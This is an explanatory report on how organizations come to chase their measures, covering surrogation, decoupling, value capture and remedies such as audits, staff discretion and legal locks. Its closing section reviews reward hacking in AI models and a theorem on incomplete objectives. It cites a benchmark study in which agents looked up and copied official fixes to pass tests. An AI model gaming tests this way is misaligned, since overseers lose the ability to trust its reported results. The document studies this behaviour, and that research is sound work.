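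Studies of measurement without pay come closer to showing whether the goal itself changes. *Making your numbers* (Voyles, 2023) reports that Tayler's later research found that people focus on a number once they know someone is collecting it, even when no incentive is attached. Incentives make the effect stronger. The finding supports a similar claim Ridgway made in 1956.

Thinking harder may reduce surrogation. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* recorded people's brain activity as they read phrases about measures and phrases about strategy. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to the measures. People with more brain activity and longer response times surrogated less. The researchers took this as support for the idea that mental effort reduces surrogation, but people who already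 had the objective in mind may instead have taken longer because they had more to consider.

### From individuals to organizations

The experiments show that surrogation can begin quickly in people with no career at stake, but not how long it lasts or how common it is at work. A caseworker sees the machinist's face when she turns him away, which might remind her that the placement rate leaves something out. But she may also have heard her managers discuss that rate every Monday for ten years, which is longer than any experiment lasts.

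An organization can also correct its members' mistakes or make them worse. One skeptical colleague might stop a team from confusing the survey score with satisfaction, but the confusion could spread if skeptics never get promoted. As Simon argued, an organization's goals depend partly on the constraints it builds into people's jobs, so an agency could pursue only placements even if every caseworker privately thought this was a mistake. Surrogation can therefore cause an organization's goals to narrow, but narrowing can also occur without it.

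Famous cases of surrogation are often hard to classify for this reason. Voyles describes how the American bank Wells Fargo treated the number of accounts per customer as a sign of customer loyalty, until some employees opened accounts without customers' permission. Those employees could hardly have believed that these accounts showed loyalty, and were probably responding to pressure from above. If anyone surrogated, it was more likely the executives who looked at the totals and thought that customers were becoming more loyal.

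### Two forms of decoupling

In 1977 the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organization's daily work often differs from its formal structure even when no one is confused. They argued that organizations adopt many plans, departments and procedures because outsiders regard them as signs of a proper organization. A school or hospital without them would lose support and money. But the procedures may get in the way of the work, and different outsiders may expect incompatible things. Managers cope by separating the structure from the work. They discourage close inspection, leave the work to professionals, and assume in good faith that everyone is doing a proper job. They also keep goals vague or easy to satisfy. For example, a hospital undertakes to treat patients rather than to cure them.

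Decoupling can protect an organization's broad purpose or hide its loss. The training agency might satisfy the state with a well-presented placement report while its caseworkers go on counseling. Or its charter might still promise dignity while its caseworkers do nothing but fill vacancies. An outsider who read only the documents would wrongly conclude that the agency had narrowed its goal in the first case and kept its broad goal in the second.

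In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell called this policy-practice decoupling and described a second form, means-ends decoupling, in which people carry out a policy faithfully but it has little connection with the end it is supposed to serve. Suppose the state requires a 12-page development plan for every trainee. Caseworkers conscientiously spend three hours on each plan, but nobody knows whether the plans help anyone find work. If the agency takes on 20,000 trainees a year, the plans take 60,000 hours a year, which is the full working time of about 33 caseworkers.

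Bromley and Powell argued that the second form was becoming more common. As outsiders demand more evaluation and accountability, organizations find it harder to adopt a policy only on paper, so they put it into practice whether or not it works. Bromley and Powell expected this to make organizations more complicated, keep them in constant reform, and divert resources from their main purposes.

A well-run agency completes every plan, whereas a badly run one may leave the plans blank because it lacks the staff or discipline, and its caseworkers then have more time for trainees. Better management could therefore bring practice closer to policy while increasing the time spent on work of no known value. That would fit the account in which capability causes narrowing, although a good manager might also be the first to check whether the plans work and ask the state to drop them.

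Means-ends decoupling does not require surrogation either, since the caseworkers may think the plans are pointless. If the state stopped requiring the plans, we would expect caseworkers to stop writing them and the share of trainees in lasting work to stay the same.

### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is more concerned with what people care about than with what they do. In *The Score*, Nguyen (2026) describes value capture. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle and still developing. An institution offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the person begins to use that version to make decisions instead.

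Nguyen's own example is the ranking of philosophy journals. As 99% Invisible tells the story, nobody told him to care about the rankings, but everyone in the profession talked in those terms, and he came to assume that success in philosophy meant publishing in higher-ranked journals. After ten years he was so bored with what he was writing that he nearly quit. Instead he stopped pursuing the metrics and followed his own curiosity, which looked likely to ruin his career.

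Value capture resembles surrogation, but one can occur without the other. Someone who surrogates no longer distinguishes the measure from what it stands for. A philosopher whose values have been captured may know exactly how little a journal's rank indicates about an article's quality and still want to publish in a highly ranked journal. Better information would therefore help more with surrogation than with value capture.

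Nguyen thinks capture is harmful for two main reasons. The first draws on Porter's point that numbers are useful because strangers can interpret them in the same way. To make that possible, an institution has to leave out whatever depends on the particular person or place, which may be what made the value worth having. The second is that captured people let someone else work out what they should care about. People normally revise their values when a way of life leaves them bored or ashamed, but captured people cannot adjust the standard they have adopted to their own experience. Nguyen does not object to scores in games, where they can encourage creativity and players can stop caring about them when the game ends. It is much harder to stop caring about a score when one's career depends on it.

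Defenders of metrics reply that critics blame the tool for its users' faults. *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, compares this to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. The article predates Nguyen's book and responds to other critics. Its comparison is a fair answer to people who think numbers cause fraud, but it is less effective against Nguyen, who argues that scores change what people want, because a speedometer seldom changes where a driver wants to go.

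A better reply is that rich and subtle values can also be bad ones. A caseworker may have a finely developed sense of which trainees deserve help that excludes ex-prisoners. Blau reported that judging caseworkers by impersonal statistics can counteract such a bias. A public agency also needs its 900 caseworkers to apply roughly the same standard, which they could not do if each kept revising it in light of experience. So Nguyen's argument is stronger as advice about how to live than as an argument against measures in public services. It still identifies a risk for the agency, because if every caseworker fully adopts the official standard, none will notice when it needs to change.

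### What family doctors did when the payments stopped

Britain's pay scheme for family doctors at first raised the recorded quality of the care it rewarded, and later allowed a large test of what happens when rewards end. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) covers 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients between 2010 and 2017. In 2014 the government stopped paying for 12 of the indicators in the study and kept paying for six others.

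Recorded quality fell immediately on all 12 indicators, compared with what earlier trends predicted, and barely changed on the six that still earned money. The biggest drop, 62.3 percentage points, was in records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points, and cholesterol control in heart patients by 10.7. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reports that all 12 were still significantly down after three years.

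These figures reflect both care and record keeping. A doctor can advise a patient to exercise without recording it, so the fall of 62.3 points may include a lot of advice that doctors still gave. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so a missing thyroid test was probably never ordered. The fall in cholesterol control is harder to interpret because, as Ho and colleagues explain, the scheme counted patients with no recorded result as having missed the target. Some of the 10.7 points may therefore represent untested patients whose cholesterol was fine.

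Minchin and colleagues concluded that some of the decline probably reflected changes in documentation, but that the drop in laboratory testing suggested care had changed too. Bruce Guthrie, one of the researchers, said in the interview *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?* (2018) that the data could not easily separate changes in documentation from changes in care. His example was advice about long-acting contraception. Records of the advice dropped sharply, but to learn whether that mattered, researchers would need to know whether prescriptions fell or unwanted pregnancies rose.

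Another reason for caution about the English results is that officials chose which indicators to remove, often because they thought performance was already high or the care was less important. Doctors may have taken the decision as a sign that they could safely do less. The Scottish results largely avoid this problem because Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly all Scottish practices with English ones, which kept the payments. The table shows some of the 16 indicators it followed.

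| Indicator | How it enters the record | Scotland compared with England after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Doctor ticks a box | 40.2 points lower |
| Foot screening in diabetes | Doctor ticks a box | 22.8 points lower |
| Control of high blood pressure | Doctor enters a number, or mentions it in the notes | 13.7 points lower |
| Blood sugar control in diabetes (loosest target) | Laboratory result arrives automatically | 5.0 points lower |
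| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | Computer creates the prescription | No clear difference |

Recorded care fell more where the record depended more on what a doctor chose to enter. Morales and colleagues inferred that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on actual care. They add that care plans and foot checks take time, so some of the large drops in those records may reflect real drops in care. Doctors also had some discretion over blood pressure records, because a reading counted if they entered it as a number but not if they only mentioned it in their notes. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that readings that counted toward payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of year and tended to be right at the target.

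In terms of the three explanations for the training agency's higher rate, the doctors' behavior looks like a mixture of decoupling and a response to pay. The boxes they ticked had partly stopped reflecting the care they gave, and thyroid testing fell when they were no longer paid for it. There is little sign that doctors in general had come to define good care by the indicators, because doctors who had would have kept meeting them. The steady prescribing is consistent with doctors having cared about their patients' health throughout, but it is weak evidence, since repeat prescriptions tend to continue unless someone stops them.

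Ho and colleagues suggest that the payments may have weakened doctors' own motivation to maintain quality. For 14 groups of indicators with data on both changes, they found that introducing payments had raised recorded quality by a median of 1.4 points after three years, while withdrawing them lowered it by 3.9. But the two figures are not quite comparable. The estimate for introducing payments assumes that quality would otherwise have kept improving at its earlier rate, which may make the gain look too small. The estimate of the loss doesn't need that assumption, because quality was fairly stable before the payments ended.

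Steady performance after a payment ends also doesn't necessarily show that doctors have made the goal their own. Morales and colleagues describe an earlier study that found no decline in eight indicators after their payments were removed, but practices still earned money indirectly for seven of them. For example, practices were no longer paid for measuring a heart patient's blood pressure, but they were paid for keeping it under control, which they could not show without measuring it.

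Morales and colleagues had no data on hard-to-measure care or care that the scheme had never rewarded. If doctors had been neglecting unrewarded care for the money, it should have recovered once the money stopped. Scotland abolished the scheme partly to give doctors more time for patients, but the study could not show whether longer conversations replaced the care plans that doctors stopped recording.

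## Which countermeasures worked

Scotland abolished its payment scheme to deal with the side effects. Most governments and companies don't want to give up that much control over work they cannot watch, so they have tried other remedies, such as giving staff more discretion, auditing the figures, separating conflicting duties, and writing purposes into law. In experiments on individuals, using several measures for one goal and giving people a choice of strategy reduced surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as the goal itself. Most researchers who study these remedies record whether reports became more honest or whether staff finished more work, but few record what happened to unmeasured work. Capability here means size and management capacity.

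### More discretion for staff

A caseworker has little reason to find out whether a client drinks, or whether a certain employer fires people in their fourth month, if a target determines whom she helps. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in 1997 that people gather this kind of knowledge only when they have real authority to act on it. Relaxing targets could therefore improve both what an organization knows and how its staff spend their time.

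In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) compared ways of managing Nigerian civil servants by combining a survey of management practices with independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects. Organizations that gave officials more autonomy completed a larger share of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed a smaller share. In an earlier draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in autonomy went with an 18 percent higher completion rate, and the same increase in incentives and monitoring with a 14 percent lower one. These are correlations, and managers may monitor most closely where projects are already failing. Completion is also a countable measure that can miss whether a project was useful, because a finished well could be in the wrong village.

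A randomized experiment in Pakistan avoids the first problem. Oriana Bandiera and three colleagues worked with the government of Punjab and 600 officers who buy supplies for public offices. Officers who were given more independence from the auditors who approve purchases paid 9 percent less for goods of the same quality. Performance pay had little effect unless the auditor approved purchases promptly. But the price and quality of goods like printer paper are fairly easy to check, so the experiment is better evidence that controls can waste money than that discretion protects unmeasured work.

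Foreign aid is much harder to check. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2018) analyzed more than 9,000 projects that nine aid agencies carried out between 1994 and 2013. Evaluators had rated each project's success on a six-point scale. Honig scored the agencies' autonomy by how secure their political support was and how readily they gave up control. He used an index of state fragility to measure how unpredictable each country was.

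All the agencies did worse in more fragile countries, but the drop was much smaller for the more autonomous ones. Honig's model predicts that an agency with the least autonomy would be rated more than half a point lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia, compared with a gap of about 0.06 points for an agency with the most autonomy.

Since one agency's "4" may be another's "3", Honig could compare only how each agency's own ratings changed between countries, so the results don't show which agencies did best in stable places. The study also covered only nine agencies and had to treat each one's autonomy as fixed. But the pattern still held after Honig accounted for who had evaluated each project, and Honig found no sign that autonomous agencies had chosen easier countries or kinds of work.

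Two projects in South Africa in the mid-2000s illustrate how reporting can change the work. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) both wanted to help town governments manage their money and services. USAID sent trainers to hold sessions and count attendance, which one participant called counting "bums on seats." The sessions took place and the figures were accurate, but people who worked on the project thought the training achieved little. DFID placed advisers in the towns for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported on. Honig judged DFID's project substantially more successful, though not an overwhelming success. His comparison covers only these two projects and is based largely on interviews.

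USAID had many management systems, including about 200 standard indicators, down from 500. According to Honig, it relied on numbers because it feared Congress. This fits Porter's claim that distrust leads organizations to quantify. It also suggests that managers may be unable to give staff discretion unless their funders are comfortable with it.

Discretion also has drawbacks. Field staff can serve themselves, make mistakes or favor people they like. Honig expects tight control to work better where the work is predictable and the targets fit its purpose. "It's horses for courses," he said in a lecture quoted in Devex's *Why we should trust the implementers, not head office*. IGC's *Choices, choices*, a response to Honig's book on the subject, objects that discretion assumes staff are motivated, and recommends better hiring.

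### Audits and surprise checks

The state could keep its placement target and also phone a sample of trainees on day 120. The calls would make it harder for the agency to count a two-day trial job as a placement, though they would not measure dignity.

The best test of this kind of remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two coauthors ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent others to repeat some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the plants cut their pollution. More accurate figures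 helped here because the auditors measured something very close to what the government cared about.

In other cases, misconduct moved to something the auditors did not check. Benjamin Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads, and had engineers estimate what each road should have cost. When the government raised the chance of an audit from 4 percent to 100 percent, the share of spending that officials could not account for fell by eight percentage points. But village officials also gave more of the road-building jobs to their relatives.

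Checks also depend on the people who must act on them. In Rajasthan, India, a charity used time-stamping machines to monitor nurses at government clinics, and the health administration agreed to dock the pay of those who were often absent. Attendance roughly doubled at first. Then administrators excused more and more absences, and after 16 months the monitored nurses came to work no more often than unmonitored nurses, as Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster reported in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008).

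Large, capable organizations may respond to a surprise check only while it lasts. In a 2017 study, Michael Barnett and two coauthors compared patients admitted to US hospitals during unannounced inspections with those admitted in the weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03 percent of patients admitted in inspection weeks had died, compared with 7.21 percent of the others. At major teaching hospitals, the figures were 5.93 and 6.41 percent. If the inspections caused the difference, these hospitals could do slightly better than they usually did, but a visit every few years did not make the improvement last.

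### Hidden indicators and second tests

Caseworkers who don't know which part of their work the state will check have a reason to do all of it well, but only if the reward is large enough, as the economist Edward Lazear explained in 2006. Suppose good work in each of five areas costs the agency $2,000 a year, and the state pays $5,000 for a good result in one of them. If the state announces the area in January, the agency works on that area alone. If the state picks the area at random in December, work on each area earns $1,000 on average, so the agency does none of it. If the state raises the payment to $15,000, each area earns $3,000 on average, and the agency works on all five.

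Less predictable tests might encourage broader teaching, but the evidence is indirect. Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak found in 2014 that tests in New York, Massachusetts and Texas repeatedly covered some parts of the official curriculum and left out others, and that students did better on questions about the parts that came up often. They did not study what happens when tests are made less predictable. Changing the questions makes results harder to compare from year to year, which is one reason test designers repeat them.

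A second test with no consequences can show whether gains on the first are real. When Kentucky began to reward and punish schools for their results in the early 1990s, fourth-grade reading scores on the state's test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found no gain on a national test that had no consequences for Kentucky's schools.

Such a test is cheap because it needs only a sample of pupils, and large state school systems have used it for decades. But it only detects the problem, so state officials still have to act on the result, and they may prefer the better score. The second test also covers only subjects such as reading and mathematics, so it can't show whether music lessons have suffered. The test would stop working if officials attached rewards to it.

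### Supervisors' judgment and balanced scorecards

A supervisor who knows the work can reward things that no indicator covers. Tahir Andrabi and Christina Brown tested this in a randomized experiment in more than 200 private schools in Pakistan. Some teachers could earn a raise based on their pupils' test scores, others could earn one based on their principal's judgment, and the rest got a flat raise. Both kinds of performance raise improved test scores by about the same amount. However, pupils whose teachers were paid for scores did worse on other outcomes than pupils whose teachers were judged by their principals. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers measured outcomes that the test-score incentive didn't reward.

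Supervisors can also ignore the broad goals that an organization asks them to consider. In the early 1990s, Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed the balanced scorecard, which adds measures of customers, internal processes and learning to financial ones. Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer studied a major financial services firm that used a balanced scorecard to award branch managers' bonuses. Supervisors could decide how much each measure counted. They put most of the weight on financial results, changed the criteria from quarter to quarter, and ignored some measures that predicted future profits. Branch managers complained of favoritism, and the firm eventually replaced the scorecard with a formula based only on revenue.

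An experiment by Marlys Lipe and Steven Salterio suggests that this can happen without favoritism. They gave business students scorecards for two divisions of a company and asked them to evaluate the managers. The students relied on the measures the divisions shared and largely ignored those designed for one division. Shared measures are easier to compare, but the measures unique to a division are often the ones that describe its particular purpose.

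Rachel Griffith and Andrew Neely reported a more favorable result in 2009. A large distribution firm introduced bonuses based on a balanced scorecard in every branch of one division, and the researchers used another division for comparison. The scheme had some effect on performance, and branches with more experienced managers responded better. Capability therefore seems to have helped people use a broad set of measures, though the study concerned branch performance, not neglected work. Managers also have to spend time collecting, discussing and disputing the measures.

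### Separating conflicting duties

Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated the companies' safety. That April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. Within weeks, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" must be divided. By late 2011, Interior had one bureau for leasing, another for safety and environmental enforcement, and a separate office for revenue.

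The division of labor at the training agency left nobody responsible for the machinist, but this split was meant to give safety, the neglected aim, its own bureau with no lease sales to protect. Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, quote a national commission's finding that combining the duties had "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals." Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told them that safety had come up mainly after accidents before the split, but that afterward a safety official automatically attended regular meetings with the department's leaders.

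The public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan disputed that conflicting duties explained the disaster. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) describes an early version of his argument, which became the book *Structured to Fail*. A Cato Institute review of the book reports that Carrigan compared 144 federal agencies using OMB's program grades and found that regulators with other duties scored 32 percent lower than other regulators. Since those grades rewarded measurable goals, they may exaggerate the gap. Even if the gap is real, splitting such an agency may not improve it. Congress had pressed MMS to raise revenue, and it could press a separate leasing bureau to do the same. Carrigan concluded that combining regulation with other duties can be better than separating them.

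Setting up the new safety bureau was much quicker than making it a capable regulator. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the bureau still used investigation procedures from before the disaster and had no criteria for choosing between warnings and fines. In 2011, the bureau had its regional environmental staff report to a division chief at headquarters, so that regional managers could not put oil production first. In 2015 it reversed this without a clear explanation. GAO later recorded that the bureau had carried out all of its recommendations, some as late as 2020 or 2021.

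The separation was also easy to undo. A secretary's order created it, and another ended it on July 10, 2026. The second order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, reunited the leasing and safety bureaus but kept revenue collection separate. Officials argued that the two bureaus had duplicated leadership and computer systems, that safety rules had become stricter since 2010, and that companies' operational failures were the main cause of the disaster. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmentalists questioned the decision because it reversed reforms that followed the disaster. Lawmakers asked GAO to examine whether the reorganization removed the "firewall" between development and safety, according to the Office of Rep. Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*.

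Cruickshank thinks safety could remain a priority in the merged agency if its leaders want that. Researchers will have trouble separating the merger's effect on accidents from the effect of staff cuts, though. The two bureaus had already shrunk from about 1,500 employees to 1,000, and the administration proposed cutting them to 874.

### Hiring and training

Microfinance banks need to serve poor borrowers and cover their costs, but people who have worked in charities or banks tend to care more about one of these goals than the other. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compared how two pioneering Bolivian lenders handled this. Banco Solidario hired people with relevant experience, who split into rival groups. Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes hired people with little experience and trained them to focus on running the operation well. The paper concluded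 that hiring and training were crucial early on for building a shared identity, but could reduce the tension between the two goals only to a limited extent.

Inexperienced staff know less at the start and need more training. More seriously, the training encourages them to care about a means, which is the danger Merton described. Loan officers who take pride in accurate files and prompt repayment may quarrel less about poverty because they think about it less. The comparison also covers only two lenders, which differed in other ways, and the lesson may not apply to a bank that already employs thousands of experienced people.

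### A guardian for each goal

*Bowing Before Dual Gods* (Smith and Besharov, 2017) follows Digital Divide Data through its first ten years. The organization hired disadvantaged people in Cambodia and Laos to enter data for paying clients, supported their education and helped them into better jobs. The paper attributes its survival partly to "guardrails", which are people, structures and outside relationships that protected either the business or the social mission. From 2005, the organization had separate goals and financial statements for the business and the social mission, and it later appointed a director to work only on the social mission.

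The guardrails helped protect both the business and the social mission. In 2004, a board member with financial experience warned that the organization would run out of cash within three months, and its leaders then concentrated on the business. In 2008, a review against the separate goals found that the business was doing well but the organization had made little progress in spreading the model to other places. Board members demanded more attention to social impact, and the leaders began planning to expand beyond Southeast Asia. By 2010 the organization had 500 computer operators and had helped more than 400 into better-paid jobs.

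The guardrails ensured that a social mission survived, but they did not stop the leaders from redefining it. At first the leaders used quotas for groups such as disabled people, orphans and abused women. After 2005 they looked for people who were both disadvantaged and skilled, and from 2007 they recruited through a partner that gave aptitude tests. Smith and Besharov describe this as adapting the mission to sustain it, but it might also be called creaming, which means selecting the people who are most likely to succeed.

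The study relied on 34 interviews and a large archive, but it covered a single successful organization, which Smith and Besharov chose partly because it was unusual. One of the two researchers was also a friend of the founder. The arrangement required long debates among senior people, and managers left if they valued only one of the missions. This case can't show whether the arrangement would work in a much larger organization.

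### Locking in the purpose

Founders can also try to bind their successors by law. In Denmark, charitable foundations control large companies such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. In 2018, Steen Thomsen and colleagues reported that foundation-owned companies borrowed less than others, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. This may be because foundations are more patient owners, or because founders choose this form for companies that are already sound. An organization can also survive without staying loyal to its purpose, as Michels argued a century ago.

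Locks can be expensive. In 2002 a charitable trust that supported a school for needy children planned to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the local community, and the trustees gave up the sale. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that losing the sale cost the company's shareholders, including the trust, about $2.7 billion in value. The lock held because a public official enforced it, but the school may have been worse off.

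Benefit corporations have weaker protection. These are for-profit companies whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. In the US, usually only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. The law professor J. Haskell Murray checked an early sample and found that fewer than one in ten had published the public benefit report that state law required. In France, the food company Danone wrote social and environmental aims into its statutes in 2020, with the support of nearly all its shareholders. Less than a year later, after activist investors complained about the company's financial results, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change, though the aims stayed in the statutes.

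OpenAI recently tested such a commitment. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it reinstated him within days after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. The board's formal control was of little use because the employees could take their skills elsewhere.

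In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It argued that it needed far more capital than donors could provide, and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Former employees and other critics objected that the nonprofit would lose the power to put the mission ahead of profit. After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, so outside officials preserved part of the original restriction, as they had with Hershey. The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, who must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. Critics still objected that the restructuring removed the limit on investors'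 returns and that largely the same people sat on both boards.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation too, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors didn't. Its leaders argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. They promised regular reports on risk and a public plan for safety work instead. Critics replied that a pledge means little if a company drops it when competition makes it hard to keep, and that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually with nothing to force a halt.

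This change weakened a commitment without moving the company toward something easier to measure. The old rule was more definite than the judgments that replaced it. The company may be right that the new policy serves its broad purpose better. But the promise was a company policy, so no attorney general had to approve the change.

### The remedies ranked

The table ranks the remedies by how well researchers have isolated their effects, not by how large those effects are. The evidence is generally strongest for remedies that change a single practice, which experimenters can assign at random, and weakest for those that change a whole organization.

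| Remedy | Strength of evidence | What it achieved | When it failed or might fail | Tested in large, capable organizations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits and surprise checks | Strong: randomized experiments | More honest figures, less pollution and less missing money | Officials excused absences, or misconduct moved elsewhere | Partly: large governments ran the checks, mostly on small units; one nonrandomized study covered major hospitals |
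| More discretion for staff | Strong for buying supplies, moderate for aid | Lower prices; smaller losses in unpredictable countries | Staff lack motivation, or funders lack trust | Yes: governments and aid agencies |
| Supervisors' judgment | Fairly strong: one randomized experiment | Higher test scores with less harm to other outcomes | Superiors used it to favor financial results | Yes: the financial services firm, where it failed |
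| A second test without consequences | Strong for detecting inflated scores, weak for preventing them | Revealed that gains were not real | Officials ignore it or attach rewards to it | Yes: state school systems |
| Balanced scorecards | Moderate and mixed | Some improvement, mainly under experienced managers | Evaluators ignored the unfamiliar measures | Yes: a distribution firm and a financial services firm |
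| Separating conflicting duties | Weak: one main case | Gave safety a regular voice | New bureau was slow to improve, and a later secretary reversed the split | Yes: a federal regulator |
| Legal and ownership locks | Weak for protecting a purpose | Longer survival; some control preserved | No outsider enforced them, or staff and investors had more power | Yes: several large companies |
| Hidden or rotating indicators | Weak: theory and indirect evidence | Possibly broader effort | Rewards are too small, or results become hard to compare | No direct test |
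| A guardian for each goal | Weak: one successful case | Kept both missions alive for ten years | Leaders redefined the mission | No |
| Hiring and training | Weak: two lenders | Less conflict between staff | Staff may come to value the means | No |

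## What AI models and teams of AI agents do

Researchers can run experiments on AI models that they could never run on a hospital or a school. They can give 50 copies of a model the same task, read everything each copy did, and repeat the test with a larger model or with eight copies working together. Capability in this section means either how able a single model is, judged by its size, its generation or its scores on general tests, or how many agents work in a team. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as editing files or sending emails.)

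Much of the evidence concerns reward hacking, the AI counterpart of gaming, in which a system scores well on its training or test signal without doing what its designers meant the signal to reward. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which gives a model a numerical reward for each attempt and adjusts the model to get higher rewards. The model can learn to exploit any flaw in the reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) warns that reward hacking may become more common as capable models learn more sophisticated exploits.

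### A theorem about objectives that leave something out

There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble from strong optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- the person always prefers more of every attribute;
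- resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another;
- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall;
- the robot keeps going until its objective is as high as possible, and the person never revises that objective.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective covers only revenue and engagement. Overall utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The table shows what could happen, using invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

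| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's objective | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first because the designers had too little revenue and engagement. It then keeps taking resources from diversity and well-being until both are at zero, and the designers end up worse off than when they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process settles, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If well-being were still above its minimum, the system could give up a little of it for more revenue, so the process would not have settled.

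That result alone does not guarantee harm, since the gains might outweigh the losses. Their main theorem gives the exact condition for a guarantee, which is that no attribute can rise or fall without limit among achievable outcomes that keep utility at or above a given level, whatever that level is. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete objective can leave the person below any level of utility, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition fails if, for example, each additional unit of revenue always lowers well-being by exactly one unit and the person values both equally, because the robot could then trade one for the other forever without making the person worse off.

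In Baker's model of incentives, an agency that ignores unrewarded work produces none of it, and its capability doesn't affect the result. The robot can also use up good things that existed before it arrived, so a weak system that stops partway may help while a stronger one with the same objective does harm. This is the clearest theoretical argument that capability itself can be the problem.

But the theorem describes where unlimited optimization ends and does not predict how far any actual system will go. NeurIPS's summary of the paper's peer reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), includes a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. People can also change an objective when they dislike the results, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can make the robot useful again. Other researchers have proposed limiting how strongly a system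 optimizes, according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026).

Early experiments found similar patterns in small systems. In 2022, Alexander Pan and two colleagues reported that more capable agents sometimes earned more of a flawed reward and less of the true one. The same year, Leo Gao and two colleagues reported that optimizing harder against a learned reward first improved the true result and then worsened it.

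### Reward hacking across model generations

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed the automatic tests for benchmark tasks. AI judges read the record of each attempt and counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade.

The table shows the share of passed tasks in which at least one passing attempt broke the rules. The highest rates came from SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents fix problems in existing software. Some tasks came with a record of the software's later changes, including the official fix, and agents looked up the fix and copied it.

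| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Reward hacking rose steeply with capability up to the middle column, then fell sharply in both developers' newest models. Fable 5 had violations on 25 tasks where Opus 4.7 had none, and the reverse was true of only one task, so the newer model used shortcuts that the older one had not. The newest models also passed fewer tasks, but this explains little of the fall, because Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67 percent even on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

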